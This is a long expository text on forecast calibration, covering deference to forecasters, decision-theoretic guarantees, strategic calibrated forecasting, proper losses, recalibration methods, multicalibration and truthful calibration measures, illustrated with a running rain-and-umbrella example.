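The philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known condition of this kind in 1980. His *Principal Principle* says, roughly, that a person who knows that the objective chance of an event is $p$ should believe in the event to degree $p$, unless she also has evidence about the outcome that bypasses its chance. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible. For example, someone who has already seen a fair coin land heads shouldn't still give heads a probability of one half. Lewis thought that facts about the past are normally admissible, since the present chance already reflects them.

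The condition for adopting a forecast must be much stricter. A listener who knows that tomorrow's walk is on the coast shouldn't adopt the pressure forecaster's 0.7 as their own probability, because that forecast doesn't take location into account.

### From a good record to a belief

Suppose a listener is certain that the forecaster will be calibrated over some set of $n$ days marked 0.7, and that tomorrow is one of them. She is then certain that it will rain on $0.7n$ of these days. If she is coherent, her probabilities of rain on the separate days must add up to the same number:

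$$\mathrm{Cr}(Y_1 = 1) + \dots + \mathrm{Cr}(Y_n = 1) = 0.7\,n.$$

If she also has no reason to think rain is more likely on one of these days than on another, the $n$ probabilities are equal, so each is 0.7 and she defers to the forecast.

She doesn't have to be certain that the forecaster is calibrated. Suppose she gives calibration a probability of 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the possibility that it rains on only half of these days. Her probability of rain on each day is then $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, which is close to the forecast of 0.7.

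The argument fails when the listener knows something relevant about tomorrow. If she knows the weather record and whether she will walk on the coast or inland, then on days marked 0.7 she will give rain a probability of 0.8 for a coastal walk and 0.6 for an inland one. If the two kinds of day are equally common, her probabilities still average 0.7, so she can still believe that the forecaster is calibrated. But she no longer has a reason to adopt the forecast on any particular day. To adopt it on a coastal day, she would have to believe that it rains on 70% of the coastal days marked 0.7.

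In general, to adopt a forecast as her own probability, a listener who knows $G$ needs to believe that the forecaster is calibrated given $G$. This condition is stricter the more she knows. Ordinary calibration is enough if she knows only the forecast, but she needs pointwise calibration if she can see all the forecaster's inputs. Listeners to a public forecast know different things, so multicalibration over the groups they would use allows more of them to defer to it, at least approximately.

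In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman criticises the claim that people can simply treat calibrated predictions as correct. The claim holds for a decision-maker who has only the prediction, but she remarks that this version is nearly a tautology. Hospitals want doctors to review a model's predictions partly because a doctor may have information the model lacks, such as the patient's mood. If nobody expected doctors to have such information, the hospital could automate the decision. So in many cases where people want an expert to use a model's predictions, calibration alone doesn't justify adopting the model's number.

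### Trusting an expert without copying her

Lewis's principle and the deference condition both require people to adopt a given probability as their own. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong model of deference, because experts can be unsure whether they are the expert.

Suppose a listener knows that one of two forecasters, Ann and Bob, is better informed, and considers it equally likely to be either. Ann is 90% sure that she is the better informed, and Bob is 80% sure that he is. The listener wants to defer to whichever forecaster is better informed. If the listener learns that this forecaster gives Ann a 90% chance of being the better informed, the forecaster must be Ann, because Bob gives her only 20%. The listener should then be certain that Ann is better informed, rather than copy her 90%.

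Under a popular repair, the listener adopts the opinions that the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This solves the problem with Ann and Bob but is too permissive. Suppose each of them is 80% sure that the other is better informed. Whichever of them is better informed would become certain of it once told, so the listener can satisfy the repaired principle. Yet that forecaster would lose every even-money bet on who is better informed.

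Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let her make it for you rather than make it yourself with your present opinions. The listener would defer in the original case, where the better-informed forecaster is always closer to the truth than the listener's 50%, but not in the altered one. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which requires that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least $t$, your own estimate must also be at least $t$.

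Total Trust is also useful for forecasters who have no doubts about themselves but are experts only on the weather. An example from the paper, retold with rain, involves a forecaster with this record:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 250 |
| 0 | 250 | 0 |

This forecaster isn't calibrated, and a listener who knows the record should believe 0.5 when the forecast is 0.6. But she would still rather let the forecaster decide than decide without a forecast. Suppose she loses 11 units by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 9 by getting wet, so that carrying it is worthwhile when the probability of rain is above 0.55. Without a forecast, her probability of rain is 0.5, so she never carries the umbrella and loses 500 × 9 = 4,500 units. If the forecaster decides, she carries it on 750 days, of which 250 are dry, and loses 250 × 11 = 2,750. She does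 best by hearing the forecast and correcting 0.6 to 0.5, which reduces her loss to 250 × 9 = 2,250.

A forecaster can deserve trust without being calibrated. A listener who believes that a forecaster is calibrated, and knows nothing else relevant, has no reason to adjust the forecasts before adopting them as their own probabilities.

### Predicted and actual costs

Höltgen gives a reason to act on calibrated forecasts that doesn't depend on what anyone believes about a single day. Let $u_i(1)$ be the value to a person of what happens in case $i$ if the event occurs, and $u_i(0)$ its value if the event does not occur. Her expected utility in that case is $p_i u_i(1) + (1-p_i)u_i(0)$. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated on *sets of equal utility*, then her expected utilities add up to exactly what she receives:

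$$\sum_i \big[p_i u_i(1) + (1-p_i)u_i(0)\big] = \sum_i \big[y_i u_i(1) + (1-y_i)u_i(0)\big].$$

To see why, subtract the left side from the right, which leaves

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,u_i(1) \;-\; \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,u_i(0).$$

The first sum can be split into sets of cases with the same value of $u_i(1)$. Calibration on each set means that its forecasts add up to the number of events in it, so the differences $y_i - p_i$ add up to zero and the set contributes nothing to the sum. The second sum vanishes in the same way when the cases are grouped by $u_i(0)$. Which cases in a set turn out to be events makes no difference, because they are all worth the same to her.

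In the earlier umbrella example, the loss is 1 unit for carrying it on a dry day and 3 for being caught in the rain without it, so the threshold for carrying it is a 0.25 probability of rain. A person who relies on the pressure forecaster therefore always carries it, while one who relies on the full forecaster leaves it at home on inland days with high pressure.

| Kind of day | Pressure forecaster, predicted cost | Pressure forecaster, actual cost | Full forecaster, predicted and actual cost |
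|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, low pressure | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Coast, high pressure | 175 | 150 | 150 |
| Inland, low pressure | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Inland, high pressure | 175 | 200 | 150 |
| All 1,000 days | 500 | 500 | 450 |

Over the whole record, both forecasters predict the total exactly, but the pressure forecaster's figure for each kind of day is wrong by 25 units.

A walker might go out only on inland days with high pressure. If she relies on the pressure forecaster, she expects to lose 175 units by carrying the umbrella and 225 by leaving it behind, so she carries it. She actually loses 200, and would have lost 150 by leaving it behind. The forecasts mislead her about the loss from each option and about which option is better, even though they are calibrated over the 1,000 days.

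Höltgen's condition can also fail for a person who goes out every day, if the stakes vary. Suppose wind on the coast doubles both the inconvenience of an umbrella and the unpleasantness of rain. The threshold is still 0.25, and a person who relies on the pressure forecaster still carries the umbrella every day. She expects to lose 500 units on the coast and 250 inland, or 750 in total, but her actual losses are 400 and 300, or 700 in total. Coast and inland have different utilities, so the forecasts would have to be calibrated in each place separately.

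*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) makes a similar distinction for people who don't know how to interpret side information. Someone might know that an event has a probability of 0.9 and learn a further fact without knowing whether the event is more or less likely when that fact holds. If she allows every probability consistent with what she knows, they range from 0 to 1. The opposite fact would have had the same effect, so she seems to lose information whatever she learns. Grünwald shows that she can ignore the fact and keep using 0.9 if what she stands to gain or lose doesn't depend on it. On average, her decisions will then turn out exactly as well as she expects. This guarantee no longer holds if someone offers her different bets depending on the fact.

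A person who can predict the total loss correctly can also compare policies. If the forecasts are calibrated at each value and the stakes are the same every day, Höltgen's result applies to every policy of the form "carry the umbrella when the forecast is above $t$". The policy with the lowest predicted loss then has the lowest actual loss among these policies, though not necessarily among all possible policies. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to carry or not carry an umbrella over 1,000 days, and the best is to carry it exactly when it rains. Only perfect forecasts of 0 and 1 would correctly predict the loss for every one of them.

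### No surprises and no regrets

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for someone who bases decisions on calibrated forecasts alone. Her average loss is what the forecasts led her to expect (*no surprises*), and no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have done better (*no regrets*).

The forecaster who says 0.9 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure provides neither. Someone who relies on these forecasts carries the umbrella on the 500 low-pressure days and leaves it at home on the 500 high-pressure days. She expects to lose 50 units from carrying it on dry days and 150 from getting wet. But 150 of the low-pressure days are dry and 150 of the high-pressure days are rainy, so she loses 150 + 450 = 600 units instead of 200. In hindsight, she can also see that the simple rule of treating every 0.1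 as a 0.3 would have reduced her loss to 500, because she would have carried the umbrella every day.

Her *swap regret* is the most that such a rule could have saved her. Any change the rule makes to what she did must apply to every day with the same forecast, so it can't pick out individual days in hindsight.

Forecasts are calibrated exactly when they leave no swap regret, meaning that no relabelling of the forecasts would help anyone, whatever their costs. If it rained on 30% of the days marked 0.3, the action that is best at a probability of 0.3 was also best for those days taken together. Now suppose it rained on a share $w$ of the days marked $v$, and $w$ differs from $v$. Then the forecast $v$ leads someone whose threshold lies between $v$ and $w$ to the wrong action on those days, and relabelling it as $w$ would save her money. Foster and Vohra's randomised method relies on this connection,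 because it works by keeping swap regret low.

This is hard to check from data. If every forecast in a sample is slightly different, a rule can relabel each one with the outcome that followed it and appear to save a great deal. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate the largest possible saving if all relabellings are allowed. The saving can be estimated if the rule may never give a higher forecast a lower label than it gives a lower forecast, as in the change from 0.1 to 0.3.

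The guarantee covers only rules that use the forecast alone. People who follow the pressure forecaster have no swap regret, but those who also know the location could save 50 units by leaving the umbrella at home on inland days with high pressure.

### How much is calibration worth?

Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht write in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond its use in communication. They think it gives forecasters and their audience a shared understanding of the numbers, and they quote a headline from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, "When We Say 70 Percent, It Really Means 70 Percent". To illustrate how little else calibration means, they use a constant forecast of one half, like the base-rate forecaster's.

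Another of their examples shows how easily a forecaster can pass a weak test. Suppose that each evening she must name a temperature that the next day's maximum has a 90% chance of not exceeding. She can name 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and minus 1,000 on the tenth. The maximum will then be at or below the temperature she names on exactly 90% of days, even though her forecasts use no information about the weather. Someone who checks only that overall share will miss the trick, which becomes obvious when the days are sorted by forecast.

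Höltgen replies that calibration also leads to better decisions. Calibration rules out swap regret, so following the forecasts is at least better than doing the opposite. Even the base-rate forecaster is useful in this way, since always carrying the umbrella leads to a loss of 500 units, compared with 1,500 for never carrying it. If two forecasters are equally good at telling wet days from dry ones, the calibrated one leads to decisions that are at least as good. People can also use calibrated forecasts to compare policies in advance.

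The umbrella figures support Höltgen's claim that miscalibration can do harm. Only the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 distinguishes wet days from dry ones, yet a person who relies on that forecaster loses 600 units, compared with 500 for one who relies on the base-rate forecaster, so information taken at face value can be worse than none. But Perdomo and Recht are right that calibration adds no information of its own. They also point out that no method can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Höltgen's theorem doesn't remove that worry, because it assumes calibration on the cases in which the person has to act.

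### Calibrated forecasters with something to sell

Suppose the full forecaster now has a stake in what its listeners do because it rents out umbrellas by the day. If it reports honestly, its customers rent umbrellas on 750 of the 1,000 days. It could instead say 0.3 on all 500 high-pressure days, even though it knows the probability is 0.4 on the coastal days and 0.2 on the inland ones. Rain falls on 150 of those 500 days, so the forecasts are still calibrated. But customers now rent umbrellas on all 1,000 days, and their costs, excluding the rental fee, rise from 450 to 500 units.

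Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how far a forecaster can depart from the true probabilities and still be calibrated. They study an expert who knows these probabilities and a listener who follows her forecasts as long as her record stays calibrated. In their weather example, the probability of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The expert can pass the calibration test by forecasting 80% and 20%, or 60% and 40%, but not 100% and 0%. To pass with 60% and 40%, she says "60%" on two thirds of the days when the true probability is 80% and on one third of the days when it is 20%, and "40%" on the rest.

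In general, a calibrated forecaster can merge true probabilities into averages but can't spread them further apart. Calibration therefore prevents exaggeration but still allows vagueness. Within these limits, she can do exactly as well as an expert who could commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal, a situation economists study as Bayesian persuasion.

In another of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the probability of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vaguer ones keep users on the site longer. With a suitable balance between these interests, the calibrated policy that serves it best is to announce 15% or 85%. A user who invests whenever she sees 85% is right 85% of the time, but with honest forecasts she would have been right 95% of the time. She cannot discover this from the platform's record. Jain and Perchet also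 prove that, in the long run, a listener who follows calibrated forecasts never does worse than with the best single action repeated every day. This guarantee also holds for the umbrella customers, who end up carrying an umbrella every day.

Real calibration tests allow small errors, which a forecaster can exploit. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, calculate the best policy for a forecaster who is allowed a small average calibration error and whose gain depends only on what she announces. Under this policy, her high forecasts can be too high and her low forecasts too low, while her forecasts in between are exactly calibrated. If no error is allowed, the problem is again one of Bayesian persuasion.

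Deferring to a calibrated forecaster doesn't require believing that the forecaster is candid. If the forecast is a customer's only information, 0.3 is still the right degree of belief for her, though she may feel cheated when she discovers that the forecaster rents out umbrellas. She can do better only by getting other information, such as the place.

### A single decision with high stakes

The argument for deference applies to a single day, because the other days marked 0.7 may matter only to other people. Höltgen's argument is about totals, so it doesn't apply to a single day. The pressure forecaster's errors cancel over 1,000 days, but not for someone who goes out only once. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, states that for an agent who acts once, acting on a calibrated forecast is best only on average, and only among policies that use nothing but the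 forecast.

A person facing one grave decision may not care about the average outcome. Suppose a farmer can either cut her hay today, gaining 10 units if tomorrow is dry and losing 30 if it rains, or wait and get nothing. The forecast probability of rain is 0.2. Cutting has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$, so a farmer who faced this choice every week should cut. But if losing 30 units would make her lose the farm, she may prefer to compare the returns she can count on with a probability of at least 90%. That return is a loss of 30 if she cuts, because the chance of rain is more than 10%, and 0 if she waits, so she waits.

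Simeone proves that a cautious person can make this kind of choice by finding a set of outcomes with a total probability of at least 90% and preparing for the worst of them. Dry weather alone has a probability of only 80%, so the farmer's set must include rain. But common methods for constructing such sets guarantee the 90% only on average over all cases, so on days like the farmer's, the set may contain the actual outcome less often. Even a cautious farmer therefore needs a probability that holds given what she knows.

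Doctors may also have to defend a single decision in court. As Hullman points out, a doctor accused of negligence may need to show that nobody could have made a better decision with the information available. The model's calibration can't show this, because another calibrated model might have estimated a different risk from the same patient's records.

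## How training produces calibrated forecasts

A computer program trains a learned forecaster by adjusting its rule $f$ to lower a penalty, called a *loss*, on past cases with known outcomes. The usual losses score each case separately and don't compare forecasts with frequencies, so training can produce calibration as a by-product but doesn't guarantee it.

### Losses that favour the true frequency

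The two most common losses are the squared loss, $(p - y)^2$ for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$, and the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Suppose the event happens in a share $q$ of some set of cases, and the forecaster says $p$ in all of them. The average squared loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecast $p$ affects only the first term of the average squared loss, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, so the loss is lowest only when $p$ equals the true frequency $q$. The same is true of the average logarithmic loss, because its slope in $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative below $q$ and positive above it.

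A loss is *proper* if reporting the actual probability gives the lowest expected loss, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Some natural-looking losses are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, and it rained on 70% of days, the average daily penalty would be 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a forecaster would have to exaggerate to minimize it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, recalls that statisticians first thought of proper losses as a way to reward human experts for stating their real opinions, long before computers produced weather forecasts.

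Squared loss and logarithmic loss differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the forecast probability of rain is 0.99 and the day is dry, the squared loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. Raising the forecast to 0.9999 barely changes the squared loss but doubles the logarithmic loss to 9.2.

### Splitting the loss

Let $C = E[Y \mid f(X)]$ be the frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast. Applying the formula above at each forecast value and then averaging gives

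$$E\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big] = E\big[(f(X)-C)^2\big] + E\big[C(1-C)\big].$$

The average of $C$ is the overall frequency $\bar y$, so the last term equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of $C$. Therefore

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(C)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variance}}.$$

Resolution is the variance of the event's frequency across forecast values. For the weather record, the outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, no matter who makes the forecasts.

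| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Pressure | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Full | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.1 by pressure | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The full forecaster's frequencies of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 differ from the average of 0.5 by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean of the squared differences is 0.05. Its remaining loss of 0.20 comes from variation in the weather that place and pressure don't determine.

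The forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 has the same resolution as the pressure forecaster, but its exaggeration adds as much squared loss as its resolution removes, so it ties with the base-rate forecaster. Under logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it ranks last. Bröcker shows that every strictly proper loss splits into three terms of this kind, with other measures of distance and variability in place of squares. But he also notes that different losses can rank two forecasters differently when one is miscalibrated.

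### Why a low loss may leave a forecaster miscalibrated

A program that could choose any rule would minimise a strictly proper loss with $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, which is pointwise calibrated, but real programs choose from a limited family of rules. Logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total $t$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-t})$. On the weather record, the best logistic regression is exactly the full forecaster, because low pressure multiplies the odds of rain by six both on the coast and inland.

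Training can also produce badly calibrated forecasts. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is a single number between −3 and 3. The event never happens below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. No S-shaped curve can follow these two jumps. The curve with the lowest logarithmic loss climbs from about 0.19 to about 0.81 between −1 and 1, where the frequency stays at 50%, so when the forecast is 0.8, the event happens only half the time. The family of S-shaped curves also contains the constant forecast 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, but minimizing the loss selects the S-curve instead because its gain in resolution outweighs its calibration error.

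The family cannot relabel its own forecasts. Calibrated forecasts leave no swap regret, and Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower that loss. This explains why decision trees do well. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in a final group the same number, so the program can relabel any group without adding questions to the tree.

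Other models come close to calibration for a similar reason. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) say that many learning methods do roughly what John Venn described, grouping cases that they treat as similar and finding the frequency of the event in each group. In a simulation, the researchers trained logistic regression to predict whether a document was about a certain topic. They had generated the documents themselves, so they could compute the true probabilities. The model's forecasts were far from those probabilities but were almost calibrated.

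### Nearly calibrated

Nobody expects a neural network to relabel its outputs in arbitrary ways, so Błasiok and colleagues allow only gentle adjustments. An adjustment replaces a forecast $v$ by $v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes faster than $v$ itself. Let the *gap* be the most that any such adjustment could take off the expected squared loss. They compare it with the smooth calibration error $s$, here the largest value of $E[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))]$ over all $\eta$ of this kind with values between −1 and 1. Their theorem is that

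$$s^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2s.$$

The proof expands a square. After an adjustment, the expected loss is

$$E\big[(Y-f-\eta)^2\big] = E\big[(Y-f)^2\big] - 2E\big[(Y-f)\eta\big] + E\big[\eta^2\big].$$

The middle term can lower the loss by at most $2s$ and the last term only adds to it, so the gap is at most $2s$. If $\eta$ attains $s$, shifting the forecasts by $s\eta$ instead of $\eta$ lowers the loss by at least $2s^2 - s^2 = s^2$, so the gap is at least $s^2$. Any shifted forecast outside the range from 0 to 1 can be moved to the nearest end, which only lowers the loss further. So if no gentle adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar theorem holds for logarithmic loss, with adjustments to the log-odds.

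The theorem holds however far $f$ is from the true probabilities, so it may help explain why deep neural networks trained on logarithmic loss are often well calibrated even though they are far from ideal. A few extra layers can make a gentle adjustment. If such an adjustment would have lowered the loss noticeably, the training, or an engineer trying a deeper network, would probably have found it already. Błasiok and colleagues call parts of this explanation informal and speculative.

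This explanation fits the exceptions. An earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated, and engineers had trained them on small data sets until they fitted the outcomes exactly. No adjustment could then lower the loss on the training cases. But a network is calibrated on new cases only if no adjustment would lower its loss on those cases, and memorising the training examples does not ensure this.

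### Recalibration on held-out cases

An engineer can also do the relabelling as a separate step after training. She sets some cases aside before training, runs the finished forecaster on them, and looks for a function $g$ such that $g(f(X))$ has a lower loss than $f(X)$. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the calibration error in a proper loss equals the amount by which the best possible $g$ would reduce that loss. Methods for finding $g$ differ in which functions they allow.

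*Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by one number and adds another. *Temperature scaling* only multiplies. For the forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying the log-odds by 0.39 gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Because temperature scaling estimates only one number, chance patterns in the data are unlikely to distort it much, but it can't correct more complicated errors.

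*Isotonic regression* allows any $g$ that never gives a higher forecast a lower label. Suppose that, in three equally large held-out groups with forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the events occur 40%, 70% and 60% of the time. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method pools those two groups and relabels the three forecasts as 0.40, 0.65 and 0.65. *Binning* divides the forecasts into ranges and replaces each forecast with the frequency of events in its range.

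The cases must be held out of training because a model with many inputs can fit any set of training outcomes. Gao and colleagues study a common model that draws a boundary between two kinds of case and then applies logistic scaling. If there are more inputs than training cases, and no training case's inputs are a weighted sum of the others', the model can match any pattern of outcomes in those cases. Its apparent calibration on them is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated on other cases.

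Recalibration is limited because, as Bröcker proves, no function of a forecast can have more resolution than the forecast itself. The pressure forecaster is already calibrated, so the best $g$ leaves its forecasts unchanged, and the loss stays at 0.21. Even if an engineer knows that the forecaster's 0.7 is too low on the coast and too high inland, $g$ receives only the number 0.7, so it gives both kinds of day the same forecast.

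Engineers usually stop training when the loss on held-out cases is lowest. Berta and colleagues tracked two parts of that loss, the calibration error and the remainder, while a network learned to classify images. The two parts reached their minimums at different times, so stopping at the lowest total is a compromise that minimises neither. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when the loss *after* temperature scaling is lowest, and then recalibrating. In their tests on images and other kinds of data, this gave a smaller final loss.

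### The multicalibration algorithm

To repair the pressure forecaster, a program has to look at more than the forecast. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues takes a collection of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. It can start from any forecaster, or from 0.5 everywhere, and it divides the forecasts into narrow ranges. Then it repeats one step:

1. Find a group and a range of forecasts in which the average forecast differs from the frequency of the event by more than about $\alpha$.
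2. Shift all the forecasts for those cases by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.

It stops when it finds no such difference. When the groups are coast and inland, four steps turn the pressure forecaster into the full forecaster.

| Cases | Forecast | Frequency of rain | New forecast | Squared loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, forecast 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2075 |
| Coast, forecast 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2050 |
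| Inland, forecast 0.7 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2025 |
| Inland, forecast 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2000 |

Each correction changes the forecast by 0.1 on a quarter of the days, which lowers the loss by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two forecasters relies on the same calculation.

When groups overlap, correcting the forecasts for one can make those for another less accurate. For example, the groups might be coast, inland, low pressure and high pressure, with every forecast starting at 0.5. One possible run corrects the coast to 0.6 and inland to 0.4, then changes the coastal forecasts to 0.8 for low pressure and 0.4 for high pressure, then raises the inland low-pressure forecast to 0.6. Coastal and inland days with high pressure now share the forecast 0.4, but it rained on 30% of them, so the algorithm lowers both to 0.3. This makes the coastal high-pressure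 forecast wrong, because 0.4 was exactly right. Two more corrections, one for coast and one for inland, return that forecast to 0.4 and lower the inland high-pressure forecast to 0.2.

The algorithm can't return to an earlier set of forecasts, because the loss fell at each of these eight steps, including the one that made the coastal forecasts worse. To bound the number of corrections, suppose each group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, the ranges have width $\lambda$, and the algorithm skips any part of a group that makes up less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of that group. Each correction then changes the forecasts for at least a share $\alpha\lambda\gamma$ of all cases by about $\alpha$ or more, which lowers the loss by at least about $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. Errors in the estimated frequencies reduce the guaranteed amount to about a sixteenth of that. Since the loss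 can't fall below zero, the number of corrections is at most a constant times $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$.

With real data, the program has to estimate the frequencies from a sample, and each correction determines which cases it looks at next. If it keeps using the same sample, it will eventually correct differences that are only due to chance. A new sample for every step would prevent this but would require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the program learns from the sample. It submits its current average for a set of cases and receives only the answer "close enough" unless the average is clearly wrong. The answers also contain a little random noise, so that no single case affects them much. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which doubles when the number of groups is squared. Computing time is a greater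 obstacle because it grows in proportion to the number of groups. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no algorithm can avoid a heavy dependence on that number in general.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any family of forecasters, some multicalibrated forecaster has a squared loss within $6\alpha$ of the best in the family. For $\alpha = 0.01$ that guarantee is weak, since 0.06 is more than the whole difference in loss between the base-rate and full forecasters. Their proof also shows that the corrections make the forecasts more accurate if they change them a lot, which is more encouraging than the bound.

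### Why not train on calibration error?

Minimising calibration error alone would not favour the full forecaster over the base-rate forecaster, as both have an error of zero. With a finite sample, it would tend to favour the base-rate forecaster, which uses only one value. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the ordinary calibration error of a sequence of forecasts divided by the number of cases. Chance alone makes this positive, and it tends to be larger when the forecaster uses more values, because fewer cases share each one.

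Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an extreme example. Every case has a different probability between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster who knows them all reports them. She never repeats a number, so every case is its own group and the measured error is at least 1/3. Someone who always says 0.5 has a measured error close to zero in a large sample. Someone who always says 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated but still has a lower measured error than the forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

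Grouping the forecasts into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with $n$ cases and $m$ bins, a truthful forecaster whose forecasts are spread over all the bins has a measured error of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, while a constant forecast has one of about $\sqrt{1/n}$. With 100 bins, the truthful forecaster's measured error is therefore about ten times larger.

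A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can misreport what she knows to cancel earlier calibration errors. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) raised the question of which calibration measures reward honesty, and found that almost all existing ones fail to. In a version of their example with rain, the weather comes in blocks of three days: the first is a toss-up, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and the frequency of rain on her 0.5 days will usually differ from half by chance. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on the first day. If it rains, she says 0.5 again on the dry day, and if it doesn't, she says 0.5 on the wet day. It then rains on exactly half of her 0.5 days, so her calibration error is zero, even though she gave a 50% chance of rain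 on days when she knew the weather. Squared loss does penalize this strategy, averaging 1/6 for her and only 1/12 for the honest forecaster.

### Truthful measures

Proper losses reward honesty, but they don't measure calibration on its own. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet it has a squared loss of 0.25 however long the record is. Haghtalab and colleagues want a measure of calibration to be *complete* and *sound*. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's error becomes negligible in a long record, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. It should also be *truthful*, so that reporting the actual probabilities gives the lowest expected error.

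Hartline and colleagues constructed the first measure with all three properties, for cases where outcomes are independent and revealed only after all the forecasts are made. A dividing line $q$, chosen at random between 0 and 1, splits the $T$ forecasts into two bins, those below $q$ and the rest. Each bin's total is the sum of the differences between forecast and outcome. The measure is the sum of the two squared totals, divided by $T^2$ and averaged over all choices of $q$.

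Its truthfulness depends on a fact about variances. If case $t$ has probability $p_t$ and the forecaster says $r_t$, the expected square for a bin $B$ is

$$\Big(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)\Big)^2 + \sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t),$$

because the variances of independent outcomes add up. Adding the bins together gives the second sum over all the cases, however the forecasts divide them. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering cases into one bin or another, and honest forecasts make the first part zero. The ordinary binned error, even in its squared form, divides each bin's square by the size of the bin, and this gives an advantage to anyone who puts all the cases in one bin.

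The weather forecasters show the difference. If someone drew 1,000 new days at random, with the same chances of rain as in the record, the two measures would, on average, be roughly as follows.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Two-bin measure |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.013 | 0.00025 |
| Pressure | 0.016 | 0.00021 |
| Full | 0.022 | 0.00020 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.1 by pressure | 0.20 | 0.016 |

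Both measures detect the miscalibrated forecaster. Expected calibration error ranks the best-informed of the three calibrated forecasters last, while the two-bin measure ranks it first. On the two-bin measure, a calibrated forecaster's error is its squared loss divided by the number of days. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, under any truthful measure, a calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error than a less informative calibrated one.

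The method also extends to more than two outcomes. In tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relation between accuracy and the usual measure of calibration error, so the choice of bins could determine which model looked better calibrated. The relation stayed the same with the truthful measures. Confidence calibration, which checks only the outcome with the highest forecast, needed an extra correction because a forecaster can improve its score by changing which outcome it ranks highest.

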